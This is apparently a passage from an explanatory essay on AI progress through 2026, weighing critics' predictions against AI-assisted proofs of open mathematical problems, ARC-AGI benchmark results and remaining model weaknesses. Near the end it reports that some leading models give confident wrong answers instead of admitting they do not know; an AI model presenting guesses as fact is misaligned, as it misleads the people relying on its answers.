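| 2.5 times | 1.5 times | 2.9 |
| None | 3 times | 3.5 |
| 2.5 times | 9 times | 1.3 |

If compute grows only 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, the same fall in loss takes about six months longer. The delay is small because much of the fall comes from better methods. If methods also improve more slowly, because there are too few chips to run experiments, the time doubles. In the last row, AI doubles the pace of research on methods, so one year brings two years' progress (3 × 3), which more than makes up for the slower growth in compute.

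Even at the full rate, the loss falls by less each year: 0.10 in the first, 0.06 in the second and 0.04 in the third. The time needed to reach a given loss also depends heavily on the floor. If the floor is 0.60 instead of 0.50, reaching a loss of 0.63 takes 12,000 times the effective compute. That would take 3.5 years at the full rate, or 4.7 years if compute grows 2.5-fold a year.

The assumption about pretraining has failed before. Starting from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 in March 2023, the same calculation predicts a loss of about 0.62 by September 2025, but OpenAI's actual loss had barely changed by then. The company was short of chips, had trouble scaling up pretraining, and found that it gained more per dollar from reinforcement learning. Developers may also choose to delay pretraining. Faisal reports that in late November 2026 Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by six weeks because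 it was concerned about AI systems improving themselves.

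## Whether models can solve problems unlike their training data

Forecasting a model's loss doesn't tell us whether it can go beyond what people have already written. Several critics predicted that scaled-up models would keep failing at hard, unfamiliar problems, and some were specific enough to check against what happened in 2026.

### What the critics predicted

In *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence*, Lunt predicted that newer self-supervised models would "barely improve" at new games at least as computationally complex as chess, even if their scores on traditional benchmarks kept rising. Lunt's reasoning was that the models would still be spreading their capacity over every pattern in the data. Lunt also expected them to keep failing at novel, difficult problems in general.

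In *Deep learning is hitting a wall* (March 2022), Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that predicting words is not the same as comprehension, and that scaling laws might stop holding, as Moore's law arguably had. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), he wrote that AI companies were making only mild improvements and had not solved what he considered the core problems of unreliability, hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and occasionally absurd reasoning. He thought trustworthy AI would probably need new ideas.

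Yann LeCun ridiculed Marcus's 2022 article, but he too now doubts that scaling language models will lead to human-level AI. LeCun's calculation about compounding errors implies that very long answers should almost always be wrong.

François Chollet devised the ARC-AGI tests, which use puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI systems. When his foundation released the second version, it wrote that "scaling up" alone does not close the gaps the test exposed (ARC Prize, 2025). Before releasing the third version in 2026, the foundation expected AI to need many more moves than people to solve an unfamiliar game.

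### Open problems in mathematics

Open problems are a good test of novelty because there is no published solution to copy. The first well-known one that a language model settled was a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős. He thought that if you place n points on a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only barely faster than n. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

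By July, the model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture held that if a map defined by polynomials stretches space by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. The counterexample, in three dimensions, sends different points to the same place, so no map can undo it. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that it is extremely quick to check but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it.

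In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Each of the puzzle's n variables is true or false, so there are 2^n combinations. Under the hypothesis, each extra variable multiplies the worst-case solving time by at least some fixed factor above 1. The new algorithm takes 2^o(n) steps, so that factor shrinks towards 1 as puzzles grow. The time may still grow too fast to settle P versus NP. Anthropic reported that its own model had found the core of such an algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's release.

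The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that certain zeros of the "zeta function" all lie on one line. This limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. Up to one million there are 78,498 primes, and the estimate is about 78,627, an error of 129. If the hypothesis is true, then for all but small N the error is less than

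√N × ln N / (8π)

which is about 550 for a million.

### How new were the ideas?

Two earlier results on the zeta function help to show whether models can solve problems unlike their training data. In August, Scientific American described a paper by an unreleased version of Claude that made progress on an unresolved question about the function. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the paper seemed to provide one. Anthropic says the result was an unintended by-product of a more ambitious request. Claude wrote up the findings and recommended that a human number theorist check them. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then worked out how the findings related to earlier research.

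On 6 October, OpenAI released a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The full hypothesis puts all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function on one line, while the weaker form only keeps them a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can occur. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* that the proof was one of more than 350 results published that day, and that some later needed correction or withdrawal. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a person who had proved the result would instantly win a Fields Medal. But the ideas were mostly familiar. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford says that people had toyed with many of them but lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine them.

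Keating thinks the proof of the full hypothesis uses "completely different ingredients". Maynard thinks it is too early to say how much of the proof is a conceptual breakthrough and how much relies on existing techniques. In March, Tao had said that mathematicians were fairly sure the problem would require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields.

Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. Alpöge admitted he was not yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared the pair to a skilful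 jockey on a very fast horse.

The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that several separately written programs accepted it and that reviewers confirmed it proves the right statement. Nobody can read a proof that long, but Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team compressed it to about 76,000 lines. Mathematicians may therefore be able to extract the ideas and judge how new they are.

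Many people besides the critics underestimated the models. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date for an AI-assisted proof. Experienced forecasters had given a 10% chance that, by the end of 2026, AI or anyone else would solve another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis.

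### Games without instructions

Each task in the first two ARC-AGI tests shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In ARC-AGI-2, each task was solved by at least two untrained members of the public.

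In March 2025, plain language models scored 0% on ARC-AGI-2 and reasoning models scored in single digits. By mid-2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on it and 97.5% on the original test. Small systems improved too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in ARC Prize's annual contest, where entries must run offline, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. One model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard, so a system can evidently solve a fair share of these puzzles without being trained on internet text.

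ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and replaced the grids with 135 turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. People solved all the games, while the best AI models scored below 1%.

The scoring makes that gap look wider than it was. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

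(human actions / AI actions)²

The score can't exceed 100%, and the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needed 10 actions and the model needed 100, the model scores 1% even though it finished the level.

The scores then rose very quickly:

| Model | Standard test software | Developer's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | not reported |
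| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

The columns differ in what the model can remember. In the standard set-up, it keeps only the notes it writes. The developers' features also preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and summarise long histories. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet says such features are fair if any customer can use them and nobody built them for the test. The gap between the columns shows that part of the early failure happened because the model forgot things, rather than because it couldn't work out new rules.

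But models also used to reason badly about the games. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the spring models often mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout. Claude Opus 4.7 found that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but never inferred that it had to aim the container before pouring. A few months later, GPT-6 Astra invented its own shorthand for each game's rules and used it to plan sequences of moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with OpenAI's memory features, the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize acknowledged that it had expected people to remain more efficient.

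People are still much cheaper. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or at least $170 a game, since the foundation keeps at most 110 of the 135 games for such tests. Human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. In the standard set-up, Astra scored higher and cost less when it reasoned for longer, probably because it wasted fewer moves. It scored 35.2% for $49,791 with no reasoning and 62.7% for $26,098 with the most.

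Developers may have trained their models on games like those in ARC-AGI-3 once the format became public. Results on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, give some evidence of this. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar puzzles, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Nobody has published comparable Witness results for GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2, so it is unclear how much of the later progress carries over to other games.

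### Where models are still weak

Models still have difficulty judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

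With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so the test can't show that Astra does worse than chance or that the newer models are worse than the older ones. It does show a clear gap between models and experts, and no sign that the year's progress in mathematics had closed it. But the experts' labels are opinions, so a model could disagree with them and be right.

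Some leading models also guess when they don't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis looks at the questions a model didn't answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting it didn't know. In late 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, but only 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. So the problem Marcus described has persisted in some of the most capable models, but Google's Gemini results suggest that training on text doesn't make it unavoidable.

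There is less recent evidence about physical skill. The robot arms tested with V-JEPA 2 and Odyssey-3 were still learning to grasp objects, which is much simpler than learning a trade. A robot has to deal with slipping objects and imprecise movements, whereas a model playing ARC-AGI-3 chooses from a few exact actions, and the game always responds to them in the same way.

### How the predictions did

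| Prediction | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Lunt: skill at new games as complex as chess will barely improve | No direct test; very large gains at simpler games |
| Lunt: models will keep failing at novel, difficult problems | Wrong in mathematics and theoretical computer science |
| Marcus: improvements will stay mild without new ideas | Wrong about existing methods; less clear about scaling alone |
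| Marcus: hallucinations will persist | Right about several leading models |
| LeCun: scaling language models won't produce human-level AI | Still open |
| LeCun's calculation: very long answers will nearly always fail | Wrong when the model can check and repair its work |
| ARC Prize: scaling alone won't close the gaps in ARC-AGI-2 | The gaps nearly closed, but scale was not the only change |
| ARC Prize: AI will need many more moves than people | Wrong on ARC-AGI-3 |

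The ARC-AGI-3 results are strong evidence against Lunt's prediction about games, though they don't strictly refute it. Lunt proposed new games to test whether models could learn something they hadn't seen, and ARC-AGI-3 tests this. But human testers attempted about nine of its games in 90 minutes, so the games are much shallower than chess, where players improve for decades. Models might still make little progress on a new game as deep as chess.

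In April, when models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, Chollet said that any rapid improvement on it would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports. The foundation now calls Astra's results "meaningful progress towards generalization", but not AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world often lacks.

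LeCun's calculation assumes that mistakes are permanent, and the Riemann proof shows how much that matters. Suppose each of the proof's 17 million lines had a one-in-a-million chance of containing a mistake. The chance of no mistakes at all would be

(1 − 0.000001)^17,000,000 ≈ 1 in 24 million

But Lean rejects a faulty step, and a model can then try another.

Marcus can fairly point out that developers added new ideas. His *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* quotes Altman betting that researchers will find another architecture that is as big an improvement as the transformer was. Marcus takes this as a concession, but someone can expect a better architecture without believing that the present one has stopped improving. The results later in 2026 also make his broader dismissal of existing methods hard to defend.

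### What the successes test

The systems behind these results combined pretraining, reinforcement learning and long reasoning. The results disprove the claim that current deep learning can't solve hard problems absent from its training data. They don't show whether a model trained only to predict text could have solved the same problems, because nobody tested one on them.

With OpenAI's memory features, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on ARC-AGI-3 even with reasoning turned off. This score doesn't show what training on prediction loss can achieve alone, because the model's parameters still contained what it had learned through reinforcement learning.

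The critics' best reply is that most work can't be checked the way proofs can. Marcus argued in 2025 that reasoning models did well at mathematics and programming because developers could generate huge amounts of verified data in those fields. Medicine and materials science have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. So a model could be superhuman at proofs and still, as Understanding AI suggests, struggle to plan a wedding.

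A proof checker helps in training and catches mistakes, but it can't find a proof by itself. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, and at each step there are 1,000 possible moves, of which 10 are logically valid and one leads to the goal. Without a checker, there are 10^300 possible sequences. A checker that rejects every invalid move still leaves 10^100. These numbers are invented, and real theorems have many proofs, but Lean checks only whether a step is valid, not whether it is useful. Claude and Alpöge had to judge which steps were useful, and so did the models that solved other open problems.

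Models seem to be good at choosing the next step in a proof, where training can eventually reward the right choice. The poor results on *TASTE* suggest they are much worse at choosing which research project to start, where it may take years to find out whether the choice was right, and the answer may never be clear. If so, progress outside mathematics will depend on how well developers can turn slow or vague feedback into something a model can learn from.

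Another reply is that people still choose the questions. Alpöge picked both the problem and the initial approach, and the other famous results answered questions that mathematicians had already stated precisely. The August result on the zeta function is a small counterexample, since Claude found something worth proving while looking for something else. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can invent new ideas instead of applying known ones.

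Results in machine-learning research can be checked, but less easily than in mathematics. Researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers the loss, but only by running an expensive experiment. Pachocki, writing for OpenAI, thinks models could produce many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, similar to those in mathematics. That would be a harder test of the critics' reply, because models would have to choose good experiments without a program that could instantly reject bad ones.
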